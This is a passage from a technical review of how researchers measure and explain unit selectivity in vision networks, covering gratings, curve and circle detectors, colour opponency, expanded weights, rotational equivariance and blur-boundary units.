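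The *preferred frequency* is the spatial frequency at which the response peaks. Researchers often give bandwidth as the number of octaves, or doublings, between the two frequencies where the response is half its maximum. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) responds most strongly to a period of 4 pixels, and its gain falls to half the maximum at periods of 12 and 2.4 pixels. These frequencies differ by a factor of five, so the bandwidth is 2.3 octaves. The Gabor filter with a wavelength of 5.66 pixels, which spans about one and a half cycles, has a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves.

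An experimenter who varies a grating's orientation must also decide how to set its other properties, and conventions differ. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which tests network models of mouse visual cortex, averages over phase and spatial frequency to get an orientation curve. Other studies use each unit's preferred frequency. If the experimenter uses one frequency for all units, those that prefer much finer or coarser stripes may look unselective only because they hardly respond.

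### Gratings shown to trained classifiers

Engineers who train networks to sharpen or restore images often compare two images by the activations they produce in a classifier, because this matches human judgements of quality better than comparing pixels. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2018) used gratings to test whether the units that are useful for this comparison have tuning similar to that of human vision.

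They measured frequency tuning with concentric rings, which have a definite spatial frequency but no single orientation. For orientation they used straight gratings, all at the frequency to which human vision is most sensitive. They recorded each unit's activation $a$, averaged over all positions in the image, and gave each unit two scores:

$$\mu_1 = \sum_f \mathrm{CSF}(f)\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial f}\right|, \qquad \mu_2 = \sum_\theta \left(a(\theta) - \max_{\theta'} a(\theta')\right)^2.$$

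The *contrast sensitivity function* (CSF) describes how well people see faint stripes of each frequency. It usually peaks at 6 to 8 cycles per degree of visual angle. A unit gets a high $\mu_1$ if its activation changes steeply at frequencies that people see well. It gets a high $\mu_2$ if its activation is far below its peak at most orientations.

Units in the same layer differed widely. In VGG-16's second group of layers, one unit's activation changed steeply with frequency near the human peak, while another's changed much less. In the fourth group, one unit responded most strongly near 0 degrees, while another had a flatter curve. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, the units with the highest product of the two scores matched human quality judgements better than those with the lowest. On blurred images, a tenth of the units in AlexNet's first layer did better than LPIPS, a measure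 trained on human judgements.

These scores measure usefulness for judging image quality more directly than they measure selectivity. Doubling all of a unit's responses leaves both orientation indices unchanged but quadruples $\mu_2$, so a strongly active unit can outscore a more selective one. Tariq and colleagues plot examples but do not count the tuned units in each layer or report the distribution of preferred frequencies.

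They also found that high-scoring units carry mostly brightness contrast at medium frequencies, while low-scoring ones carry more colour. The gratings appear to have been grey, which may partly explain this difference, because a colour contrast unit that ignores grey patterns would score zero on both measures however selective it was.

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether orientation tuning also appears in *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and mix information from all patches from the first layer on. They showed trained transformers gratings at 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies, and recorded activations at nine depths. For most measurements, they used directions found by a sparse autoencoder as units instead of single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of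 a few learned directions. They combined responses across the four phases by root mean square and used the frequency at which each unit had the highest vector index.

The early-to-middle layers generally had the most orientation-selective units, with half-widths mostly between 15 and 40 degrees, a range Mohan and colleagues consider typical of primary visual cortex. Mohan and colleagues also measured how closely differences between a layer's activations followed differences in angle between gratings. The type of training mattered more than the size of the network. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained without labels, the match stayed strong until about 60% of the way through. In AIMv2, trained to predict an image piece by piece, it collapsed within the first 10%. In a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, it was still rising at the last layer.

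Orientation tuning evidently does not require a stack of convolutional layers. This counts against the theory that convolution makes networks learn oriented filters, but does not refute it, because a transformer's first step applies the same weights to every patch and is therefore itself a convolution with a large stride.

The count of selective units should be read with some caution. Mohan and colleagues subtract each curve's minimum, which gives a nearly flat curve the same index as a broadly tuned one, as the table shows. They then test whether the index is higher than it would be with shuffled orientations. This tests whether the curve is orderly, not whether it varies much, and without noise even a tiny variation can be orderly. Comparing the count with that of an untrained network makes it more informative. In one large transformer, training increased the share of selective units in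 the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones.

### Drawing curves for curve detectors

A grating has no bends, so it is a poor stimulus for a curve detector. In 2020 the group that surveyed InceptionV1's early layers tested ten curve detectors in mixed3b, using both drawn curves and rotated photographs. When they rotated the photographs, each unit's tuning curve was a rounded bump around one orientation. Rotation doesn't change a curve's radius, colour or texture, so it cannot show whether they affect the unit's response.

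The group varied the drawings' orientation and radius together and mapped each unit's response to every combination. The best drawings activated units by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Such a value would be almost impossible under a normal distribution, but it is less extreme here because the activations have a longer tail. Still, a simple line drawing can activate these units much more strongly than an ordinary photograph.

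The map for each unit is roughly triangular. Nearly straight curves activate the unit only within a narrow range of orientations, and tightly bent ones activate it over a wide range. This makes sense because a tight curve contains many orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. A curve detector's orientation bandwidth therefore depends on the radius of the curve. An experiment that held the radius fixed would not have shown this.

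The maps also have thin streaks, where barely visible changes in orientation or radius shift the response by several standard deviations. The Gabor units of conv2d1 show the same sensitivity. A tuning curve sampled at wide steps can miss these jumps and make a unit's response look smoother than it is.

The detectors also respond moderately to a straight edge at the right angle, so they might be detecting any shape with the right orientation rather than curves. To test this, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. As the group rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response rose at each stage. The units therefore prefer a smooth bend, but their response falls off gradually towards straight lines. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

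To compare layers, the group drew *radial tuning curves*, which plot the response in each direction as distance from the centre. In conv2d2, the curve units have one main lobe and a weaker "echo" on the opposite side, so they respond slightly to a curve that bends the other way. The echo persists in mixed3a but is gone in mixed3b, where the ten lobes cover the circle except for some gaps. A picture of the curve that most strongly activates each unit would not show this change between layers.

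A unit that responds strongly to drawings of curves may not detect curves in photographs, so the group checked one of the ten, unit 379. It is active in about 11% of cases across the dataset. One researcher labelled more than 800 images, taken in equal numbers from each level of activation, without seeing the activations. The labels were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. Nearly all the images with high activations were labelled as curves.

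Low activations are far more common, though, and many of the images that produced them had no obvious curve. The group multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs to get its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that average. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. When they traced which mixed3a units had caused the response, they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none.

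That explanation is plausible, but the picture in the tracing method is built from the detector's own inputs, which may make curves easier to see. Labels from people outside the group would be a stronger test. The evidence that unit 379 detects curves is good when the unit is strongly active, but weaker for the low activations that make up much of its output.

### Colour selectivity

Colour needs a different index because hue goes round a circle and can also be absent. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit they took up to 100 image crops that activated it most strongly and averaged them, giving more weight to stronger activations. They then found the direction $v$ in which the average crop's colours vary most, and compared it with the axis $b$ that runs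 from black to white:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90°}\arccos\!\left(\frac{b\cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}\right).$$

$\alpha$ is 0 when the colours differ only in brightness, because the two directions coincide, and 1 when they differ only in hue, because the directions are perpendicular. By this measure, 40% of the first layer's units and 30% of the second's were colour selective, falling to about 20% in deeper layers. *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2016) had reported the same decline using an earlier version of the index.

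Because the index is computed from photographs, it can misjudge how selective a unit is for colour. A unit that responds to smooth gradients could score high because its crops are mostly sky. The index can also be too low: a unit that needs strong colour but accepts any hue would have red, green and blue crops that average to grey. Controlled stimuli that change an image's colours but keep its shapes would separate these cases. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) moved in this direction by measuring colour tuning with synthetic versions of ImageNet images as well as the originals.

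Rafegas and colleagues also tested how much the whole network depends on colour. When they made the test images grey, VGG-M's top-5 error rose from 10.1% to 26.4%. The network clearly uses colour, although the error may have risen partly because the network was trained on colour images.

In physiology, an *opponent* cell responds above its resting level to some stimuli and below it to others. A unit can be colour-selective without being opponent. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, point out that a unit excited by both red and cyan could be comparing them or just responding to either. Telling these apart requires stimuli that inhibit the unit as well as stimuli that excite it.

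Harris and colleagues used a black image as the resting level, then showed each unit grey gratings and, separately, uniform images in each of 360 hues. They sorted the units into three types for each set of stimuli:

- An opponent unit responds above the resting level to at least one stimulus and below it to at least one other.
- A non-opponent unit departs from the resting level in one direction only.
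- An unresponsive unit never departs from it.

A unit that is opponent for both gratings and hues is *double opponent*. Tuning curves are useful because a picture of a unit's receptive field can mislead. In one small network, the picture for one of the four second-layer units looked like a detector of one colour surrounded by another. The unit's tuning curves showed that it was opponent for neither gratings nor hues, since neither gratings nor colours pushed it below its resting level. It was excited by blue, most strongly at a hue of about 240 degrees.

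The main experiment tested the effect of a *bottleneck*, a layer with very few units that all information must pass through. Harris and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 32 units in the second layer and up to four more convolutional layers after it. When the bottleneck was narrow, the great majority of its units were opponent to gratings. The share that were opponent to hue also rose as the bottleneck narrowed, approaching 100% with a single unit. Most units in the layer after a narrow bottleneck were non-opponent. With a wide second layer, the mix of types was similar from layer to layer.

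Randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels of each training image removed most of the colour opponency but left the spatial opponency. A unit that compares colours is evidently useful only if colours are represented consistently across images. Rotating all hues by 90 degrees before training shifted the preferred colours roughly to match, which also suggests that the colour preferences come from the training images.

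Untrained networks had no opponent units, but this may only reflect how their biases were initialized. If all biases start at zero, as is common, every unit's response to a black image is exactly zero. Rectified responses can't fall below zero, so no unit could count as opponent, whatever its weights. In a better control, which used random weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones, some units were opponent, but the pattern across layers was missing, so training must produce that pattern.

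The result is weaker for larger images. On ImageNet pictures of 128×128 pixels, narrow bottlenecks again had more opponent units, but the effect faded quickly as the bottleneck widened. The clear division between layers appeared only partially in the narrowest networks. These networks classified only 5% to 20% of images correctly, so they are weak evidence of how a bottleneck would affect a capable classifier. The definition also considers only the direction of a response, not its size, so a response slightly below the resting level counts as much as a large drop.

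### Searching for tuning properties automatically

In all these experiments, researchers first choose a property. Dey and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with activations on photographs and searching for the properties behind them. Their search recovered the differences within InceptionV1's Gabor and colour families.

To find out what changes along each direction that independent component analysis had picked out, they chose 32 points on it, from the lowest to the highest value they had observed, and optimised an image for each. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations at one point and $\mathbf{a}'_{ij}$ the list that the image produces at position $(i,j)$, the optimisation maximises the average similarity over an $h\times w$ grid of positions:

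$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'_{ij}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'_{ij}\|}.$$

The result is a row of images that a person can check for a gradual change. In conv2d0, vertical stripes became finer along one row, and dark-to-light edges turned into light-to-dark ones along another.

In the test on artificial Gabor filters, independent component analysis succeeded, but principal component analysis did not recover angle, possibly because its directions must all be perpendicular to each other. Two other standard methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding, recovered none of the three Gabor properties. The first produced rows of images with no meaningful change, and the second produced images that differed without any visible pattern.

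Angle is hard to capture with any method of this kind. Stripes return to their starting orientation after rotating 180 degrees, so the activations trace a closed loop. Each component is a straight line and can follow only part of that loop. A row of images may show that angle matters, but it can't replace a tuning curve measured at every angle.

The search still depends on human judgement. No score measures whether a direction corresponds to a real property, and a person has to interpret each row, which takes about two minutes. Deeper layers have more units and fewer obvious properties than the two layers that Dey and colleagues studied, so it would be harder there to tell a real property from one the person has only read into the images.

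### When the right pattern is missing

A unit whose tuning curve stays at zero for every stimulus in an experiment may still be highly selective. Harris and colleagues note that their unresponsive units may be tuned to a particular, complex pattern that gratings don't contain, or may respond to nothing.

Gratings are especially limited because each has one frequency throughout, so none contains the change from fine to coarse texture that activates a high-low frequency detector. Grey gratings also leave out colour contrast, and straight stripes leave out curves, corners and small circles. Each added property multiplies the number of stimuli to test. Ten values for each of six properties make a million combinations, and the pattern a unit detects may still not be among them.

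One partial check is to compare the artificial stimuli with natural ones. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex. Throughout the network, gratings and moving patterns produced activations similar in size to those from 100 seconds of natural video, so the stimuli were not too weak overall. But a layer's activations can be similar in size even if some of its units respond only to the video.

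Comparing responses to photographs with responses to artificial stimuli is more useful when done one unit at a time. If a photograph activates a unit strongly and no artificial stimulus does, the photograph contains something the stimulus set lacks. The study of InceptionV1's curve detectors first used photographs and optimised images to choose which shape to draw, then varied the shape's orientation and radius.

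## How early units are built from earlier ones

Photographs, optimised images and gratings test a unit by recording its response to particular images. The weights describe how it responds to any image. Before rectification, a convolutional unit's response at one position is

$$z = b + \sum_c \sum_d W_c(d)\,x_c(d),$$

where $x_c(d)$ is the activation of channel $c$ in the previous layer at an offset $d$ from that position, $W_c(d)$ is the weight on that activation, and $b$ is a constant that training sets. In the first layer, the channels are red, green and blue. In later layers they are other units, and once researchers know what those units detect, each weight shows how much a given pattern in a given place raises or lowers the response.

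A claim about what a unit detects implies a pattern in the unit's weights. If a unit in mixed3b detects an arch, its large positive weights should come from units that detect edges and smaller curves, and the positions of those weights should form an arch. A large positive weight from a unit that detects green texture would show that the claim is wrong or incomplete, even if nobody had noticed a green photograph among the images that activate the arch unit most.

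A curve detector in mixed3b has 6,400 weights, one for each of 256 input channels at 25 positions, and researchers usually look only at the largest. But many small weights can together add more to the response than a few large ones. Suppose that ten weights equal 1, 500 equal 0.03 and 500 equal −0.03. An image that activates only the inputs with the ten large weights, at a strength of 1, adds 10 to the response. One that activates only the inputs with small positive weights, at the same strength, adds 15. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they don't know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on its small weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation in the weights of the curve detectors, but they didn't understand the role of many of the small weights.

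Weights between polysemantic units are hard to interpret. If a unit that responds to five unrelated patterns feeds another that also responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses.

### Expanded weights

Strictly speaking, the network doesn't contain those 6,400 weights. A curve detector's 5×5 convolution follows a *bottleneck*, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the 256 channels to a much smaller number. *Expanded weights* are the product of two successive kernels, ignoring the ReLU between them. If $A_{kc}$ is the weight from channel $c$ to bottleneck unit $k$, and $B_k(d)$ is the weight from that bottleneck unit to the final unit, then the expanded weight is

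$$E_c(d) = \sum_k B_k(d)\,A_{kc}.$$

Voss and colleagues skip over bottlenecks because the units in them are often polysemantic, while the wider layer before a bottleneck is easier to interpret. Their software replaces every non-linear operation with the closest linear one, then calculates the gradient of one layer's output with respect to an earlier layer. The same procedure works across several layers.

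Suppose a bottleneck unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the next unit adds its output with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. When $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, they give the correct contribution of 2. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, they give −2, but the bottleneck unit outputs 0, so the true contribution is 0. Expanded weights are exact when every intermediate unit is active, but when some are inactive, they include effects that never reach the final unit.

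*High-Low Frequency Detectors* calls removing the non-linearities "not a great approximation" of the network's behavior, but a reasonable guide to what would happen if the intermediate units were active. The worst errors occur when a unit adds two opposite cases, such as Gabor filters of opposite sign, because their expanded weights cancel. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in boundary detectors, which respond to a change of texture in either direction. They suggest instead calculating the gradient for a particular image, or finding the largest gradient any image can produce.

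This approximation also affects some of the earlier evidence about curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* treats their response before rectification as a linear function of mixed3a, and traces it back by multiplying each mixed3a activation by its weight. This ignores the bottleneck's ReLU, a limitation that Olah and colleagues acknowledge in their own pictures of these weights. The tracing revealed faint curves in photographs that a researcher had labelled as having none, so the reliability of that result depends on how accurate the approximation is.

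### Edges of any phase

InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution with no bottleneck before it, so a single weight connects each of its units to each unit in conv2d0. Its complex Gabor units have positive weights from several Gabor filters in conv2d0 with similar orientations, including pairs that are negatives of each other.

Take stripes with the orientation and frequency that a first-layer filter prefers, and let $p$ be their phase relative to the filter. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the filter's rectified output is $\max(0, \cos p)$, which is zero for half of all phases. Adding the output of the opposite-sign filter gives $|\cos p|$, which is still zero at 90 and 270 degrees. Adding another such pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives

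$$|\cos p| + |\sin p|,$$

which never falls below 1 or rises above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

| Phase of the stripes | One filter | Filter and its negative | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The response still drops by 29% from the best phase to the worst, whereas the sum-of-squares model of a complex cell gives a constant response. Adding four more filters, with phases halfway between the existing ones, would reduce the drop to about 8%.

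Max pooling also makes the response less sensitive to phase. Before the 1×1 convolution, the network takes each filter's largest output in a 3×3 window of positions spaced 2 pixels apart in the image. For vertical stripes with a period of 6 pixels, each step is a third of a cycle, so a single filter's pooled output never falls below 0.5. With a period of 16 pixels, it is zero for a quarter of all phases. The opposite-sign filters therefore matter most for coarse patterns and for isolated edges whose dark side may be on the left or the right.

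Similar positive weights from a filter and its negative show that the unit has no strong preference between the two. A single optimised image can't show this.

Adding filters with neighbouring orientations makes an edge unit in conv2d1 less selective for angle, but negative weights partly counteract this. According to *Curve Detectors*, perpendicular lines detected in conv2d0 inhibit these units. A hatch pattern contains both the preferred stripes and perpendicular ones, so the unit responds less to it than to plain stripes.

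### Lines and curves from short segments

A 1×1 convolution can combine patterns only at the same position. The next layer, conv2d2, has 3×3 kernels whose positions are 4 pixels apart in the image, so its units can join short edges into longer shapes.

In a made-up example, a 3×3 kernel detects horizontal lines using input from a horizontal complex Gabor unit. Its weights are 1 at the three positions in the middle row and −0.3 at the other six, and its bias is $b = -1$. A line through the middle row activates three positions, for a response of $3 - 1 = 2$. A short segment that activates only one of them gives $1 - 1 = 0$. Horizontal stripes that fill the receptive field activate all nine and give $3 - 1.8 - 1 = 0.2$. The unit therefore responds more strongly to one long line than to a short segment or a texture of stripes. InceptionV1's line units seem to have weak inhibition of this kind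 from parallel lines on either side.

A kernel that detects a small arch should take its left-hand input from a unit for edges that rise to the right, its middle input from a unit for horizontal edges, and its right-hand input from a unit for edges that fall to the right. If each matching segment contributes 1, an arch gives a total of 3 before the constant is added. A straight horizontal line activates the tilted units less, perhaps at 0.6 each, for a total of 2.2. This would explain why curve detectors respond moderately to straight edges without having a separate preference for them.

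Researchers have proposed that biological vision links short edges into contours through connections between neurons at the same level or feedback from higher levels. Doshi (2025) found that, after additional training on contour detection, convolutional networks without either of these can link edges in a way that resembles human perception. Stacked layers can therefore be enough to link edges, although InceptionV1 did not have this additional training.

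*Curve Detectors* identifies two kinds of curve unit in conv2d2. Concentric curve units prefer several nested curves with the same orientation, and may help later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Combed edge units respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out from it.

The mixed3b curve detectors combine mainly lines and smaller curves from mixed3a. Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 expanded weights from an early curve unit to a later one with the same orientation. The large positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or near zero. Smaller curves excite the later unit when they lie along its preferred curve and follow the same direction. If the early unit's angle differs slightly, its weights are often larger on the side where the two curves align best. Early curves that face the opposite way have negative weights along the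 whole arc.

These negative weights can explain why the weak response to opposite curves in mixed3a is gone in mixed3b. Suppose two early units prefer opposite curves, and each responds at 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the other's. A later unit that subtracts the second response from the first gets 0.7 for its preferred curve and −0.7 for the opposite one, and rectification sets the −0.7 to zero.

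The photographs are consistent with this explanation. The images that produce the most negative values in unit 379 before rectification contain curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. Straight lines and images without curves tend to produce values near zero. If curves at the wrong angle merely failed to excite the unit, they should produce values near zero too.

Colour contrast units also contribute to line detectors. A horizontal line unit has positive weights from units that detect different colours on either side of a horizontal boundary, whatever the colours are, and negative weights from units that detect the same contrast across a vertical boundary. Its response is therefore stronger when the colour changes across the line and weaker when it changes along the line. Images optimised to activate the curve detectors show a similar preference, with bright, opposite hues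 on the two sides of the curve.

The curve detectors also respond a little more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls *combing*. It appears in many networks, including some trained to classify scenes. Combing may help networks detect spoked wheels, clocks with marks around their rims, or fur. It may also be a side effect of how the network suppresses repeated textures. Units that detect parallel edges beside a curve inhibit the curve detector, and perpendicular lines inhibit those units, so adding a perpendicular line can reduce the inhibition on the curve detector. *Curve Detectors* doesn't favour any of these explanations.

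### A unit for none of these colours

The black-and-white unit in mixed3a, whose large weights are nearly all negative, roughly computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_i w_i c_i\Big),$$

where $c_i$ are the activations of the colour units and every $w_i$ is positive. With $b = 1$ and all $w_i = 1$, the response is 1 when no colour unit is active, 0.6 when one is active at 0.4, and zero once their total reaches 1. In logical terms, the unit computes "not (red or green or blue or …)", except that faint colours reduce its response gradually.

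A unit can't respond with negative weights alone, so it needs a positive contribution from the constant $b$ or from smaller positive weights. If that contribution comes from $b$, a blank grey wall should activate the unit as strongly as a detailed black-and-white photograph. If it comes from small positive weights on texture units, the photograph should activate it more. Showing the unit a uniform grey image would help distinguish the two cases.

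Later units use the absence of colour as an ordinary feature. Some detect colour on one side and grey on the other. Unit 208 in mixed3b combines several of these to detect a grey centre, and Voss and colleagues use it to illustrate how expanded weights can simplify a circuit. Imagine a row of five positions with colour strengths $c_1$ to $c_5$. One unit, centred on position 2, detects colour on its left and grey on its right by computing $c_1 - c_3$. Its mirror image, centred on position 4, computes $c_5 - c_3$. Ignoring rectification, their sum is

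$$c_1 - 2c_3 + c_5,$$

which is large when there is colour at both ends and none in the middle. The expanded weights show this centre-surround pattern directly, while the weights from mixed3a show only a collection of one-sided detectors. If both units were centred on the same position, their expanded weights would cancel, as they do in boundary detectors.

### Circles from curves

To detect a circle, a unit needs curve detectors arranged in a ring, each at an angle matching the circle at that point. The small-circle units in mixed3a weight the early curve units in conv2d2 this way. If every curve in the ring faces the other way, the result is an evolute detector. A picture of the inputs without their positions would therefore not distinguish the two.

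Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement at several scales in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Curve detectors in mixed3a feed a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b, and curve detectors in mixed3b feed large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. The very tiny circle detector in conv2d2 is built more simply, from complex Gabor units instead of curve detectors. It responds most to edges at right angles to lines drawn out from the centre, while another unit responds most to edges along those lines and so detects lines that spread apart.

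The ring arrangement also works for colour. Units that detect green beside purple, placed around a ring with their green sides facing inwards, make a detector for a green centre surrounded by purple.

### Rotated weights as a test for families

Curve detectors for different angles have approximately the same weights, rotated. Olah and colleagues express this regularity as

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

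Here $W_{a \to b}$ are the weights from unit $a$ to unit $b$ in a later layer, and $T$ is a transformation such as a rotation by 90 degrees. $T(a)$ is the member of $a$'s family that detects the transformed pattern. When $T$ is a rotation, the weights' positions rotate as well, so the full condition is

$$W_{T(a) \to T(b)}(Td) = W_{a \to b}(d).$$

Sixteen grids of weights connect four early curve units to four later ones, with each set spaced at 90-degree intervals. Each early unit excites the later unit with the same orientation along the curve and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. Because only the difference in angle matters, four of the grids determine the other twelve. For two families of ten evenly spaced units, ten grids would determine all 100.

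If the earlier family is equivariant, the weights satisfy this condition, and all members of the later family have the same constant $b$, then the later family is equivariant too. Rotating the image moves each input's response to the next member of its family, at a rotated position. The next unit in the later family has the same weight there as the original unit had for the original input, so it sums the same products and gives the response that the original unit gave before the rotation.

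The same calculation also applies when only the inputs or only the resulting units are oriented. A circle unit is its own rotated copy, $T(b) = b$, so rotating the image leaves its response unchanged even though its inputs are oriented. Inputs without an orientation can produce an oriented family if their positions rotate from one member to the next, as happens with high-low frequency detectors.

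One can test whether two units belong to the same family by rotating one unit's weights, replacing each input with its rotated counterpart, and comparing the result with the other unit's weights. This test doesn't depend on whether the images optimised to activate the units look alike. Boundary detectors can look like edge detectors in such images, but their inputs include units that detect changes of colour and texture, so the two can be told apart by their weights.

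The criterion also applies to hue. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between two layers of colour centre-surround units were positive for matching hues, negative for slightly different hues, and near zero for very different ones. They chose these units, like the four pairs of curve units, because their wiring was particularly clear, so the examples don't show how many of the survey's families follow the pattern.

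Even in a perfect family of rotated units, the weights would match only approximately for most angles. A square grid of weights can be rotated exactly by 90 degrees, but rotating it by 36 degrees leaves some weights between grid positions. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference to allow.

The criterion also depends partly on pictures, because applying it requires knowing which inputs are rotated copies of one another. A researcher can work this out in the first layer by rotating the kernels, then extend it one layer at a time. In practice, Olah and colleagues found the families by hand.

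*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) replaces this manual work with a measure of equivariance for comparing features at different depths. It reports that altering the training images, reducing a network's capacity and using convolution all increase learned equivariance. The measure can show how equivariant a layer is, but the weight criterion can also show which units are copies of each other and how the network produces them.

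Missing copies are harder to deal with. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps between some of their angles, and *Curve Detectors* says that *double curve* units, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill them. A double curve unit can partly substitute for a missing copy, even though it doesn't have the weights that copy would have. Combinations of units may also represent some patterns. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found that at least some previously uninterpretable units help represent interpretable features.

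Rotation also becomes less useful as a criterion deeper in the network. In the middle layers, rotated copies of the same unit are less prominent, and left-right mirror images are common, such as pairs of units that detect dog snouts.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed check of the rotation rule. It traces the curve detectors back through the layers. Gabor filters combine into rudimentary line detectors, these combine into line and early curve detectors, and those combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the direction of the shape that the later unit detects, and the units in each family are approximately rotated copies of one another. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but this repetition reduces what a person needs to understand by a factor of about 50. Cammarata and colleagues then used the rules to write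 weights by hand, and the resulting units responded much as the originals did to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the rules are enough to detect drawn curves, but the original weights may also do things that the rules leave out.

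## Units that detect a change in spatial frequency

Two groups found units that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, and gave them different names. Gratings cannot reveal this response. Entezari and Bair were testing AlexNet for sensitivity to blur when they found what they called *blur-contrast boundary units*, described in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, a preprint of December 2019. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues examined 15 units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3a, and traced how earlier units produce their responses and which later units take them as input.

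### Blurred shapes shown to AlexNet

The AlexNet experiment copied one on monkeys. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, recorded from 65 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual cortex, while showing shapes with sharp or blurred outlines. As the blur increased, 42 of the neurons responded less, but 11 responded most to an intermediate amount. Because blurring a shape also spreads it out and lowers its contrast, they tested some of the neurons with shapes 10% larger or smaller, and with sharp shapes of the same average intensity as the blurred ones. In most of these neurons, neither size nor contrast explained the preference for blur.

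An awake monkey can only look at a limited number of images, so the recordings couldn't show what drives these neurons in natural scenes. To study the question in a network, Entezari and Bair used the same 51 shapes in up to eight orientations each, for a total of 362 images. They blurred each image at seven levels, from no blur to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, and showed all 2,534 resulting images to AlexNet.

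For each unit, they found $b_{\max}$, the level of blur at which any shape produced the unit's strongest response. They used the sums before rectification, so responses could be negative. Writing $r(s,b)$ for the response to shape $s$ at blur $b$, a unit met their looser criterion if $b_{\max}$ was one of the five intermediate levels and

$$\operatorname{mean}_s r(s,b_{\max}) > \operatorname{mean}_s r(s,b) \quad\text{for } b = 0 \text{ and } b = 32.$$

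The strict criterion replaces the mean on the right with the maximum, so the unit's average response to shapes at the best level of blur must exceed its response to every sharp shape.

In AlexNet's second layer, Conv2, 62% of the 256 units responded most to a shape with no blur, and 10% responded most to a shape with the most blur. Only 28 units met the looser criterion, and seven of those also met the strict one. Entezari and Bair then searched more than 36 million patches of photographs for the ten that produced each unit's highest sums and the ten that produced its lowest.

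Five of the seven strict units respond to blur across their whole receptive field. One of them, unit 118, had a negative sum for every sharp shape and responded most at a blur of 4 pixels. Its best patches are out-of-focus parts of photographs, and its worst are regular fine textures. Unit 77 often responds to gradual shading, such as that around the body of a vacuum cleaner. Only unit 41 is a blur-contrast boundary unit. Its best patches have a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and its worst patches have the opposite arrangement. The best patches also tend to go from light to dark, so brightness may contribute to its response.

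### Why blurring a whole shape hides a boundary unit

A made-up unit shows why the experiment missed others like unit 41. Let $f$ be the amount of fine detail in one half of the receptive field and $c$ the amount of coarse contrast. Suppose the unit responds to fine detail on the right and coarse contrast on the left:

$$z = (f_R - c_R) - (f_L - c_L).$$

Suppose also that a sharp shape has $f = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ in each half it covers. Moderate blur removes most of the fine detail, leaving $f = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, and heavy blur leaves $f = 0$ and $c = 0.1$. The table gives $z$ for shapes in three positions.

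| Position of the shape | Sharp | Moderate blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half only | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Left half only | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both halves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest response, 0.5, comes from a sharp shape, so $b_{\max}$ is zero and the unit fails both criteria. Blurring increases the left side's contribution to the response by as much as it reduces the right side's. An image that is sharp on the right and moderately blurred on the left would give 0.8, higher than any response in the table, but the stimulus set contains no such image.

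A boundary unit can still meet the looser criterion if its two sides are unequal. If the left half counts twice as much as the right, the strongest response becomes 0.6, from a moderately blurred shape on the left. The averages become −0.33, 0.2 and 0.07, so the unit passes. It fails the strict criterion because a sharp shape on the right still gives 0.5, more than the average of 0.2. Such an imbalance may be why four other boundary units that Entezari and Bair describe met only the looser criterion.

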